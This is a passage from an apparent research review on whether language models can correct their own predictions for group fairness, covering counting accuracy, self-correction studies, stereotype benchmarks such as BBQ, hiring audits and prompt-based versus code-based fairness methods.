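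The model also has to connect each label with the right person. Zhang and colleagues found that models can fail at this even when they count correctly. Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters counted lists of 20 without error, but when asked for the item at a given position, it was right 84% of the time if the position was counted from the start and 16% if it was counted from the end. Reasoning raised the average accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 63% to 94% on such questions, but did little for the smallest models. Numbering the people, as Cherepanova and colleagues did, should avoid much of this problem, because the model can look for "23" instead of counting along the list, as it would have to with a row of 40 unnumbered labels.

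The table matches each step of the fairness check with its nearest test.

| Step | Nearest test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Count the men and the women | Chen and colleagues: totals of easy items | The record states the gender outright |
| Match each label to a gender | Zhang and colleagues: finding items by position | Numbers make people easier to find |
| Count positive labels in each group | Yang and colleagues: counting logged events by type | Each person must meet two conditions |
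| Compute two rates and compare the gap with a threshold | Shi and colleagues: percentages and comparisons | The posts needed interpretation, and the models could not reason |
| Count again after flipping labels | None | The model must use its revised labels |

No known benchmark gives a model two groups and two labels and then asks for both rates and their gap or ratio. This full task could be harder than its separate steps, because an early mistake carries through to the end. In an example from Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B was given a full 150-step log and got the counts wrong for five of the eight types of action. A fairness batch has only 40 people and four cells, so a current reasoning model may well count it correctly nearly every time. The non-reasoning models of 2024 probably miscount such batches regularly.

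### Counting with a tool

When Pandey and colleagues let Qwen3-VL-32B call a counting function instead of counting by itself, it was right in all 684 trials. Without the function, it had miscounted the same lists more than half the time. Tidying the lists had raised accuracy by only 2 points, so almost all of the gain came from the function.

Yang and colleagues tested a more flexible version, in which the model writes down what to count and a program does the counting. On 645 questions with known answers, this raised accuracy from 82.8% to 93.8%. In *TableRouter*, Bolourani, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that supplying a computed statistic raised accuracy on questions about tables by up to 40 points in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, even when the prompt already contained every row needed for the answer. Song and colleagues kept running tallies alongside the model while it read,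 and reached 99.3% with Gemma 4 on 1,200 Oolong questions. In all of these experiments, the models were much more reliable at using a correct number than at producing one.

WhatCounts is a partial exception. When Ríos-García and colleagues gave three of their models a tool for running Python code, accuracy rose, but so did the differences between kinds of entry. The differences probably grew because the model itself had to copy the list into the code and then submit the whole list again with its count. Pandey and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, avoided this by having a program hold the records. Self-refinement could do the same by passing the first-stage labels straight to the counter, without asking the model to retype them.

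The model can still count the wrong thing. In the live microscope system, it always reported the tool's number faithfully, but in 12 of 60 trials it had asked for the count of a narrower list than the user wanted. Yang and colleagues traced 104 of their system's errors to a definite cause within the system. In 51 of these, the model had specified the count wrongly. In one case, a search for "drawer 1" also matched "drawer 10".

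A similar error can occur in a fairness batch, because a text search for "male" also finds every "female". In the running example, the men's group would then contain all 40 people, 16 of them positive, for a rate of 0.40. The women's rate would still be 0.25. The gap would be exactly 15 points, which does not exceed the threshold, so the model would change nothing. The user can prevent this by writing and checking the counting code once, since every batch needs the same four numbers. The model then only has to choose which predictions to flip, and the program can report the new rates after each revision.

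## Experiments on self-correction: model size, reasoning and bias

Even with correct counts, a model has to change some labels without making the batch much less accurate. The direct test measured only the net effect on accuracy, so the detailed evidence on revision comes from other research. Researchers have asked models to check their answers to maths and knowledge questions and, in separate work, to avoid stereotypes or discrimination.

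### Second looks at reasoning problems

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested intrinsic self-correction with three prompts. The model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, then answered again given this feedback. A second round repeated the last two steps. Most of the questions came from GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems, and CommonsenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

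Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the true answers to decide when to stop. The model therefore never revised a correct answer, so accuracy could not fall. Huang and colleagues reproduced these gains (GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA) and then removed the true answers. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers at first, after one round and after two.

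| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 75.1 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 38.1 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 91.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 79.5 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 → 88.0 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 81.5 → 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 → 43.5 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 37.5 → 36.5 |

They think this happened because the models could not reliably judge whether an answer was right. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it did switch, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Results on CommonsenseQA were worse because its wrong options are often loosely relevant to the question, so a model looking for a fault in its answer can easily find another option that seems plausible.

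Majority voting solved more GSM8K problems than mutual criticism did with the same number of responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's answers, using nine responses in total, solved 83.0% of the problems, while a majority vote over nine independent responses solved 88.2%. Someone using self-refinement could likewise label each batch several times and take the majority label for each example before correcting them, though voting does nothing on its own to close a gap between groups.

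Huang and colleagues also warn that revision can appear to help only because the first prompt was poor. In one writing task, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 when the first prompt was vague about the requirements. When they stated the requirements fully at the start, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered it to 75.1. A comparable control for self-refinement would be to request similar selection rates in the first prompt and skip the revision.

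### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied that the prompts had caused much of the damage. Huang and colleagues had told some models to "find problems" with their answers, which implies that problems exist. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. When told to find problems, it reasoned that snakes also live in forests and changed its answer to "tropical forest".

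The reply compared three sets of prompts on six benchmarks: the original prompts, prompts that asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect, and prompts that avoided both words. All the models ran at zero temperature, so they picked the most probable next word instead of drawing one at random. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
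|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |

The neutral prompts improved every model by only about half a point to one point. GPT-3.5's score rose from 31% to 47% on one question-answering benchmark, but by less than half a point on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K.

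I think the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at zero temperature, and both lost accuracy, so randomness can't be the whole explanation. They also tried a milder prompt, which asked the model to verify its answer and explain. GPT-4 Turbo then lost only half a point on each benchmark after two rounds, or one question in 200. Llama 2 still lost about 20 points. For the stronger models, then, self-correction does harm when the prompt is leading but changes little when it is neutral.

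Self-refinement can't use a neutral prompt, because its purpose is to make the model change labels. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues assume in their analysis that a leading prompt makes a model change some extra answers at random. If a model responds to a fairness request in the same way, its flips will be no better than random ones, which the theory shows reduce accuracy several times as much as flips of borderline cases.

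The researchers also tested three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on maths and logic questions. With neutral prompts, self-correction raised accuracy by 0.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter version, 4.3 for the 7-billion version and 11.7 for the 14-billion version. Much of the largest model's gain made up for weaker first answers, which were 73.7% accurate, against 81.6% for the 7-billion version. The two finished almost level, so the results are not clear evidence that size helps self-correction.

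### Tasks with a checkable answer

The most recent evidence suggests that whether self-correction helps depends heavily on the kind of task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared a logic problem called SAT with other tasks, including BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning questions. In SAT, the model must choose true or false for each of several variables so that a formula comes out true. A solution can be very hard to find, but checking one only requires substituting the values into the formula. "Broken" below means the percentage of all questions on which a right answer became wrong.

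| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT broken | BBEH multiple-choice accuracy | BBEH broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 2.1 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 0.0 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 0.4 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 0.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 0.0 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 2.9 |

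On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 initially answered 35% of the questions correctly. When it tried to correct itself, it changed more than a third of those correct answers to wrong ones, which cancelled out all the errors it fixed. On SAT, it didn't change any correct answers to wrong ones. Two language models also rated how easily a solver could check an answer to each type of BBEH question. The rating had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from self-correction.

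In Codenames, a word-association game used in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns instead of choosing which clues to revise, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The same fault could also occur when a model corrects a batch of predictions for fairness. A user can check for it by comparing the number of predictions the model flipped with the number needed to close the gap between groups.

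The strongest model in the table improved least, partly because it had few errors left. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for a Claude model. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but left most of them uncorrected.

This last difficulty disappears when there are only two possible labels, because flipping a wrong label always makes it right. The remaining difficulty is false alarms. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models flagged 75.7% of their wrong answers and left 74.9% of their right answers alone. Suppose a model had the same rates on a batch of 40 people with 31 right labels and 9 wrong ones. It would flag about 7 of the wrong labels and 8 of the right ones, so flipping every flagged label would introduce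 slightly more errors than it fixed. The study also found that larger models were not consistently better at this kind of checking.

### Right answers kept, wrong answers repaired

A short formula connects these results. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe a model by two numbers. The confidence level, CL, is the probability that a right answer stays right after a revision. The critique score, CS, is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. If Acc is the share of right answers, then after round t

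Acc_t = CL × Acc_{t−1} + CS × (1 − Acc_{t−1}).

If CL and CS stay the same from round to round, accuracy approaches a fixed value,

Upp = CS/(1 − CL + CS),

and the remaining distance to it shrinks by a factor of CL − CS in each round. The final value does not depend on the starting accuracy. A model that starts below Upp improves with revision, and a model that starts above it gets worse. Yang, Zhang and colleagues estimated the two numbers from a single round and compared the predicted curve with five actual rounds, for eight models and eight datasets. The curves matched closely.

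In the study of error localization, the full correction system repaired 10.8% of wrong answers and broke 3.9% of right ones. So CL is 0.961 and CS is 0.108, which gives a final accuracy of 0.73. The system would therefore lower the accuracy of any predictor that was right more than 73% of the time, even though it repaired a larger share of wrong answers than it broke of right ones. Llama 3 70B started at 78% on Adult, so a revision that broke 5% of its right labels would have to repair about 18% of its wrong ones to keep accuracy the same.

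If a model flips labels carelessly, changing the same share f of right and wrong ones, CL is 1 − f and CS is f, so the formula gives an Upp of f/(2f), or one half. Repeating such flips therefore pulls accuracy towards 50%, whatever the predictor's starting accuracy.

The formula probably doesn't suit self-refinement after the first round. The model should stop flipping labels once a batch reaches parity, so CL and CS change between rounds. Both are still useful for a single correction, and computing them requires only the labels from before and after it.

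### When the target is a count

Huang and colleagues' models failed to correct themselves because they couldn't identify which of their answers were wrong. Self-refinement for group fairness doesn't require that ability, because its target is a count that the model can check, much as one can check a proposed solution to a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem.

However, an assignment that satisfies a SAT formula is a right answer, so right answers pass the check and are not revised. In a fairness batch, the check applies to 40 labels together and does not show whether any one of them is right. The batch in the running example fails the check even if all its labels are right.

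A model can therefore reach its target while making its predictions worse. The low rate of broken answers on SAT is no reason to expect a low rate here. The accuracy losses on Adult in the direct test fit this pattern.

### Stereotypes and the 22-billion-parameter threshold

The case for asking a model to correct its own bias began with *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023). The paper tested eight Anthropic models of 810 million to 175 billion parameters at several points during training from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to steer a model towards answers they like. Each experiment had three versions of the prompt: the question alone, the question with an instruction to avoid bias, and the question with that instruction, followed by chain-of-thought reasoning.

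The term "moral self-correction" is looser than "self-correction" in the reasoning experiments, because the model usually gave no first answer to revise. Instead, the researchers compared its answers with and without the instruction.

Two of the experiments used existing benchmarks. BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine kinds of social group. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model is asked who was not comfortable using the phone. The story doesn't include enough information to tell, so the right answer is that it can't be determined, and answering "the grandfather" suggests a stereotype about age. Other versions add a sentence that makes the answer clear. The bias score for the ambiguous questions is 0 for no bias and 1 if every answer follows a stereotype.

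When models were given only the question, the bias score stayed near zero below 22 billion parameters and rose to about 0.20 in larger models. For the 175-billion-parameter model, the instruction alone cut the score by about 43%, and the instruction plus chain-of-thought cut it by 84%. More training on human feedback lowered it further.

Winogender tests which pronoun a model uses for a worker, such as a nurse whose shift is ending. Ganguli and colleagues measured the correlation between the model's use of female pronouns and the real share of women in each occupation. Without the instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every model size. The instruction lowered it only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. Adding chain-of-thought brought it to about zero in the largest model, which mostly switched to "their".

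Another prompt made the opposite request, giving the real percentage of women in an occupation and asking for female pronouns with that probability. With this prompt, the largest model's correlation rose to nearly 1. None of the other experiments came as close to setting a numerical target for a group. But the prompt supplied the target for one sentence at a time, so the model never had to count its own answers or choose which to change.

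From these results, Ganguli and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-correct appears at 22 billion parameters. The evidence for that figure is weaker than it looks, because the smaller models had almost no measured bias to remove on BBQ. The threshold on that benchmark therefore partly reflects the size at which bias appears. Winogender was the only benchmark on which models of every size showed a clear bias.

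### The law-school experiment

The third experiment is the most relevant to selection rates because it involves decisions about people. Ganguli and colleagues turned each record from a 1990s survey of about 27,000 American law students into a prompt in which a law professor with a popular class and few places asks, yes or no, whether to admit the student. The prompt included the student's race, sex, entrance-exam score and undergraduate grades. The fairness instruction was to make recommendations "in no way based on" race or gender.

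The model received every record twice, once with the student described as Black and once as white, and the measure is the average difference in the probability of "yes". A negative number means the model favoured white students. The paper calls a difference of zero demographic parity, although the measure compares two versions of the same applicant, not the selection rates of two real groups.

| Model and amount of human-feedback training | Question alone | With instruction | With instruction and chain-of-thought |
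|---|---|---|---|
| 52 billion parameters, 800 steps | −15 points | +5 points | not stated |
| 175 billion parameters, 50 steps | about −15 points | −15 points | −5 points |
| 175 billion parameters, 800 steps | −3 points | between 0 and +10 points | +7 points |
| 175 billion parameters, 1,000 steps | below 0 | +10 points | above 0 |

The large models overshot. With the instruction alone, the 175-billion-parameter model reached a difference of zero after about 600 training steps, and further training made it increasingly favour Black students. With chain-of-thought, it crossed zero at about 200 steps. The instruction was to give race no part in the decision, so a ten-point preference is a failure to follow it, whether or not the preference is justified. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on whether it is, but note that favouring a historically disadvantaged group may be desirable and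 lawful in some settings.

A user couldn't have prevented this by choosing the right amount of training. The model also couldn't detect it, because it processed one applicant at a time and had no access to the average difference. Self-refinement provides the missing feedback. If the model recounts correctly after flipping predictions, it can detect that women's rate is now higher than men's and reverse some of the flips.

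Some instructions reduce discrimination without overshooting. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) reports that several prompts greatly reduced both positive and negative discrimination. One of the best told the model to ignore demographics, and another told it that discrimination is illegal. Decisions under these two prompts had a correlation of about 92% with the original ones, so most people's outcomes probably changed little.

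### Smaller models, and how deep the change goes

The threshold of 22 billion parameters is not a general minimum for self-correction. In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested seven models with 355 million to 70 billion parameters on Winogender and parts of BBQ. Every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters improved when told to avoid stereotypes. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion, beat all the Llama 2 models on BBQ, including the one with 70 billion. Phi-3 had gone through safety training, which Liu, Xue and colleagues think explains its lead. Since the models came from different families, the study can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

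Size still mattered for chain-of-thought prompting, which improved on the plain instruction across all tasks only in the 70-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion and 70-billion Llama 2 models also became more biased on every task when told to be biased. This suggests that much of the ability to self-correct is instruction-following, which would be enough for self-refinement if the instruction were precise.

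In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models recognise the bias they remove. An instruction raised Mistral 7B's score on BBQ's ambiguous questions about age from 0.59 to 0.87, and adding chain-of-thought raised it to 0.99. The researchers then asked the model which group in each story was the target of the stereotype. For four of the six kinds of bias, it did worse with the self-correction text in the prompt than without it. A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek R1 gave similar results.

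In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) found that the instruction barely changed how closely Mistral 7B's internal activity resembled its activity for biased statements. They suggest that the model takes a shortcut to the unbiased answer, which works best when that answer was already among its top choices. On multiple-choice questions, all the improvement came in the first round. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated correction settles within about six rounds on average across a wider set of tasks.

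The shortcut models use to correct themselves may come from their training data. In *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) traced the ability to self-correct to patterns in the texts used to teach it. They also found that training a model to correct its output and diagnose the fault at the same time produced conflicts.

On BBQ, this may not matter much to a user who only wants fairer output, because "can't be determined" is the right answer to every unclear question, however the model arrives at it. A table of incomes has no such safe answer. There, the model might take a shortcut and raise its predictions for the first few women on the list, which would close the gap without considering who is borderline.

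### Feedback from a separate conversation

Structured feedback works better than a general request. In *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025) had a model explain its answer, then score the explanation 0 or 1 for coherence, for using all the relevant information and for avoiding stereotypes. The model revised its answer up to three times, stopping if the explanation got full marks. The table gives accuracy on 2,118 ambiguous BBQ questions. For the last three columns, the model was told to avoid stereotypes.

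| Model | Answer only | Chain-of-thought | Answer only, instructed | Feedback in the same conversation | Feedback from a separate copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Chain-of-thought by itself made all three models worse, but a one-sentence instruction produced more than half of the total improvement. The full procedure added a few points for the two better models. For GPT-3.5, feedback in the same conversation did worse than the instruction alone.

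Models gave better feedback when a separate copy judged the answer than when they judged it in the conversation that had produced it. In one example, GPT-4o mini decided that a Hindu person, not a Mormon, had been looking for an animal to sacrifice. It gave this reasoning three marks out of three in the same conversation, while a separate copy gave it zero. This agrees with the earlier finding that models are overconfident in their own responses and supports the suggestion to paste first-stage labels into a new conversation. Llama 3 70B, which gained about three points from using a separate copy, is also one of the two models in the direct test.

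### Reasoning models on BBQ

Two studies compared the same two pairs of models on BBQ and reached opposite findings on whether reasoning models do better on the unclear questions. Each pair has an ordinary model and a reasoning model of the same size that was trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1. The first two columns come from Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, and the last two from Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*. All figures are percentages of right answers.

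| Model | Unclear (Wu) | Clear (Wu) | Unclear (Luo) | Clear (Luo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 79 | 80.0 | 87.7 |
| Its reasoning counterpart | 90 | 95 | 78.9 | 90.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93 | 93 | 98.7 | 89.7 |
| Its reasoning counterpart | 95 | 97 | 91.7 | 95.4 |

In both studies, the reasoning models did better when the story contained the answer. The results differ on the unclear questions, probably because of the set-up. Luo and colleagues asked the ordinary models to reason step by step too, while Wu and colleagues wrote separate prompts for each model and included two more categories of question. Since the result on the unclear questions seems to reverse with the prompt, it is weak evidence either way.

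Reasoning can itself introduce the bias. Luo and colleagues had people read 300 wrong answers from a reasoning model. In 85% of them, the reasoning relied on a stereotype that the story didn't support, and in 74% it added outside or invented details. When Wu and colleagues deleted the reasoning steps that another model had judged biased and gave the rest to ordinary models, those models became more accurate. But switching the reasoning off lowered accuracy. The smallest reasoning model in Luo and colleagues' study, with 7 billion parameters, fell from 84.3% to 26.1% accuracy on the unclear questions.

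Luo and colleagues then told two reasoning models to review their reasoning for those two faults and answer again. Accuracy on the unclear questions rose from 84.3% to 91.0% for one model and from 78.9% to 87.0% for the other. Accuracy on the clear questions fell from 86.2% to 84.3% and from 90.5% to 89.1%. The review reduced bias overall but made some right answers wrong, as label flips do in a fairness batch. Studies that use only the unclear questions can't detect this loss, because a model that always answers "unknown" gets full marks on them.

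### From stereotype questions to selection rates

Hiring audits are closer to the fairness task, since the output is a decision about a person. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 CVs written for jobs in Singapore. The CVs for each job had the same qualifications and differed only in details that hinted at ethnicity and gender, such as languages and hobbies. The models tended to favour CVs with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking for a short explanation before the decision did not reliably reduce these differences, and it widened them in some models and settings.

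The direction of the bias was different when the test used names instead of hobbies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used pairs of profiles that were identical except for the candidate's name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names or men. Many favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, or women, by up to 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant racial or gender gap. The researchers gave no fairness instruction, so training alone seems to have made some models overcorrect.

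Even so, newer models produce large gaps on real tables, as GPT-5 did on Adult in the tests by Li and colleagues. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women most in the hiring audit, but a Claude Sonnet model, probably from the same family, selected women at about half the rate of men in the direct test. One reason for the difference is that hiring and income prediction are different tasks. A more basic reason is that the hiring audit compares identical candidates, whereas the men and women in Adult differ in occupation, hours and other columns. A model that ignores gender completely can therefore still select them at very different rates.

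Success on stereotype questions therefore doesn't imply success at equalizing rates, and the two goals can conflict. BBQ and the law-school experiment score a model higher for giving the same answer whatever the person's group. To close a gap that comes from other columns, self-refinement has to give some women the positive label and leave men with similar records negative, which counts as discrimination by the law-school measure. Training a model to treat otherwise identical people alike could make it less likely to make these changes, but nobody has tested this.

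## Comparative experiments: correcting inside the model or in code

Self-refinement relies on one language model to predict, count and correct. A user could instead change the prompt so that the first predictions are closer to parity, or let the model predict and have a program correct the predictions. No known study has tried all three approaches on the same predictions. The nearest comparisons suggest that a well-chosen prompt loses less accuracy than self-refinement, and that conventional predictors do better than prompting when labelled records are plentiful.

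### Three ways to change the prompt

Cherepanova and colleagues tested three other methods alongside self-refinement. The simplest adds a sentence about fairness to the task guidance. They first wrote these sentences by hand, telling the model, for example, to ignore sex or to give men and women the positive label at the same rate. No single sentence worked well for all the models they tried on Adult.

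They then automated the search. In each of 100 rounds, the same language model that makes the predictions reads three earlier sentences, with the parity ratio and selection rates each produced, and writes a new one. The sentences that work can be hard to explain. With Mistral 7B on ACS Income, asking for a 3% higher probability for women gave a parity ratio of 0.98, while asking for 1% gave 0.86. On ACS Coverage, the fairest sentence for Llama 3 8B was an instruction to label men as covered if they were unemployed or had lower incomes, and women if they were employed or had higher incomes. These opposite criteria gave a ratio of 0.998.

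Soft prompt tuning adjusts numbers instead of words. A language model converts each token of its prompt into a long list of numbers, and this method trains 50 of these lists directly, starting from those of the task guidance. The training minimises

prediction error + 0.5 × |P(positive | men) − P(positive | women)|,

where the second term is the gap in predicted probabilities within a training batch. The 1,000 training records carry the model's own earlier labels, so the method needs no true outcomes for training. It does need access to the model's internals, which rules out closed models such as Claude.

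The remaining method puts solved examples in the prompt. For each person, a program finds people of the same gender with similar records and shows them with the labels the model gave them earlier. The program also controls what share of the examples is labelled high earners, trying six shares for each gender, or 36 combinations. The model is more likely to label a woman a high earner if most of the similar women in the prompt have that label. Raising the share for women could push their selection rate above the men's. With randomly chosen examples, changing the share had no clear effect.

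The table gives results on Adult, where self-refinement had its largest effect, and on ACS Coverage, where it moved both models away from parity.

| Method | Model | Adult accuracy | Adult parity ratio | Coverage accuracy | Coverage parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized sentence | Llama 3 8B | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.94 | 0.62 → 0.67 | 0.73 → 0.96 |
| Optimized sentence | Mistral 7B | 0.83 → 0.81 | 0.36 → 0.55 | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.49 → 0.94 |
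| Optimized sentence | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.51 → 0.95 | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.83 → 0.99 |
| Chosen examples | Mistral 7B | 0.83 → 0.80 | 0.36 → 0.93 | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.49 → 0.93 |
| Chosen examples | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.79 → 0.76 | 0.51 → 0.91 | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.83 → 0.93 |
| Soft prompt | Mistral 7B | 0.83 → 0.75 | 0.36 → 0.90 | 0.67 → 0.56 | 0.49 → 0.92 |

Mixtral 8x7B and Claude Sonnet started with nearly the same results on Adult, an accuracy of 0.79 and a parity ratio of about 0.5. Adding an optimized sentence to the prompt raised Mixtral's ratio to 0.95 and lowered its accuracy by one point, while self-refinement raised Claude's ratio to 0.98 and lowered its accuracy by six points. This is the paper's closest to a like-for-like comparison, and it favours changing the prompt over self-refinement.

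These methods can also worsen equalized odds. With chosen examples, Mistral reached near-perfect parity on ACS Income, but its equalized odds ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.59, a larger drop than any in the self-refinement results.

### Unequal conditions

The prompt methods ran only on the three smaller models, so no model appears in both sets of results. The way Cherepanova and colleagues picked the settings also favours the prompt methods. They reported the setting with the best accuracy on 50 labelled people, choosing among settings with a parity ratio of at least 0.9 on the test set itself, if there were any. The high ratios in the table therefore partly result from this selection rule. The self-refinement results were not selected from many candidates in this way.

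To estimate how much this could inflate the ratios, suppose the Adult test set has 670 men and 330 women, with selection rates near 0.25. Drawing another 1,000 people would typically change the parity ratio by about 0.1, so a sentence with a long-run ratio of 0.85 could easily score 0.95. The accuracy check is also noisy, because with 50 people the standard error is about 6 percentage points, larger than most of the differences between good sentences.

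The selection is less of a problem if the user only wants parity among the people being labelled. Measuring parity doesn't require true outcomes, so a user could try 100 sentences on the actual applicants and keep a fair one. The parity ratio would then be correct for those applicants, though it might not hold for the next group. But testing 100 sentences on 1,000 people takes 100,000 predictions, whereas self-refinement takes 25 batches. Cherepanova and colleagues report about 35 GPU hours per model and dataset for optimized sentences, 60 for one run of chosen examples and 120 for soft prompts.

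Cherepanova and colleagues trained their conventional baseline, CatBoost, on 50 labelled people, the same number that the prompt methods used for checking accuracy. This is a reasonable test for someone with 50 labels, but it doesn't show how a conventional method would do with thousands. They also left out conventional post-processing, so their experiments can't show whether a program would correct a language model's predictions better than the model does.

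### Correcting the model's probabilities in code

*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* tests this division of labour. The language model supplies probabilities and a standard fairness algorithm makes the final decisions:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question about each person's outcome, and read the probability it assigns to each option.
2. If the final decision may not use the person's group, also ask the model to guess the group, for example the person's race if their income is above $50,000.
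3. Use people with known outcomes and groups to recalibrate these probabilities by logistic regression.
4. Give the recalibrated probabilities to the algorithm, which learns a decision rule that meets the chosen fairness condition.

In the simplest case, the group is known and there is one score per person. Recalibration then fits two numbers, a and b, in

log-odds of the new probability = a + b × log-odds of the old one.

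If a model is overconfident, b might be 0.5. With a = 0, a score of 0.95 then becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.19. A few hundred labelled people can be enough to estimate a and b, but are far too few to train a complicated predictor.

The experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o on five datasets: Adult, ACS Income, COMPAS records of criminal defendants, biographies labelled by occupation, and online comments labelled for toxicity. The researchers removed sex and race from the first three datasets, which are tabular. This makes parity harder to reach than in self-refinement, where the model sees each person's gender.

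The experiments compared three kinds of input to the same fairness algorithms: the language model's probabilities, its internal activity, and the original columns of the table. On Adult, the probabilities gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness when there were fewer than about 1,000 labelled people. This is probably because they describe each person with only 4 numbers, compared with 97 for the original columns and 4,096 for the internal activity of the smaller Llama. With more labelled people, the probabilities stopped improving and the original columns gave a better trade-off.

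This method requires labelled data and access to the model's probabilities. Some commercial services hide the probabilities. When a service does, the paper suggests sampling several answers or asking the model for a number, but both tend to produce many tied scores.

However, reaching parity in code doesn't require labels, because a program can set each group's cut-off from the model's raw scores. Recalibration doesn't change the ranking within each group as long as b is positive, so the labels only help decide how many predictions to flip in each group, which affects accuracy. A user with scores and no labels could therefore do in code everything that the model does in self-refinement. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* describes prompt-based corrections as inconsistent, but it doesn't test self-refinement against its own method.

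Users with a few labels can also use a specialised table model. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2026) compared three ways of making such models fairer. The best was to choose labelled examples whose protected group was hard to guess from their other columns. This consistently improved several measures of group fairness with little loss of accuracy.

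### Conventional methods against prompting

Li and colleagues ran the largest comparison, testing eight conventional fairness methods against eight prompting methods. The conventional methods corrected four kinds of predictor, such as random forests and neural networks, trained on 80% of each table. The prompting methods gave GPT-4o-mini 16 solved examples. The six tasks were Adult by sex and by race, COMPAS by sex and by race, and a table of 30,000 credit customers by sex and by age.

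Li and colleagues report the gap in selection rates, not the parity ratio that Cherepanova and colleagues use. But an approximate ratio can be worked out for Adult. Let T be the share of high earners labelled correctly and N the share of low earners labelled correctly. About a quarter of the people are high earners, so

accuracy = 0.25T + 0.75N.

Li and colleagues also report the average of T and N, which is enough to solve for both and then calculate the overall selection rate. If a third of the people are women and men have the higher selection rate, the overall rate and the gap between men's and women's rates give the ratio. The last two columns below are estimates made this way, with the ratio rounded to the nearest 0.05. The equal-opportunity gap is the difference between men's and women's true positive rates.

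| Method, on Adult by sex | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Equal-opportunity gap | High earners found | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, uncorrected | 0.849 | 0.181 | 0.096 | 61% | 0.30 |
| Reject option classification | 0.776 | 0.036 | 0.157 | 79% | 0.90 |
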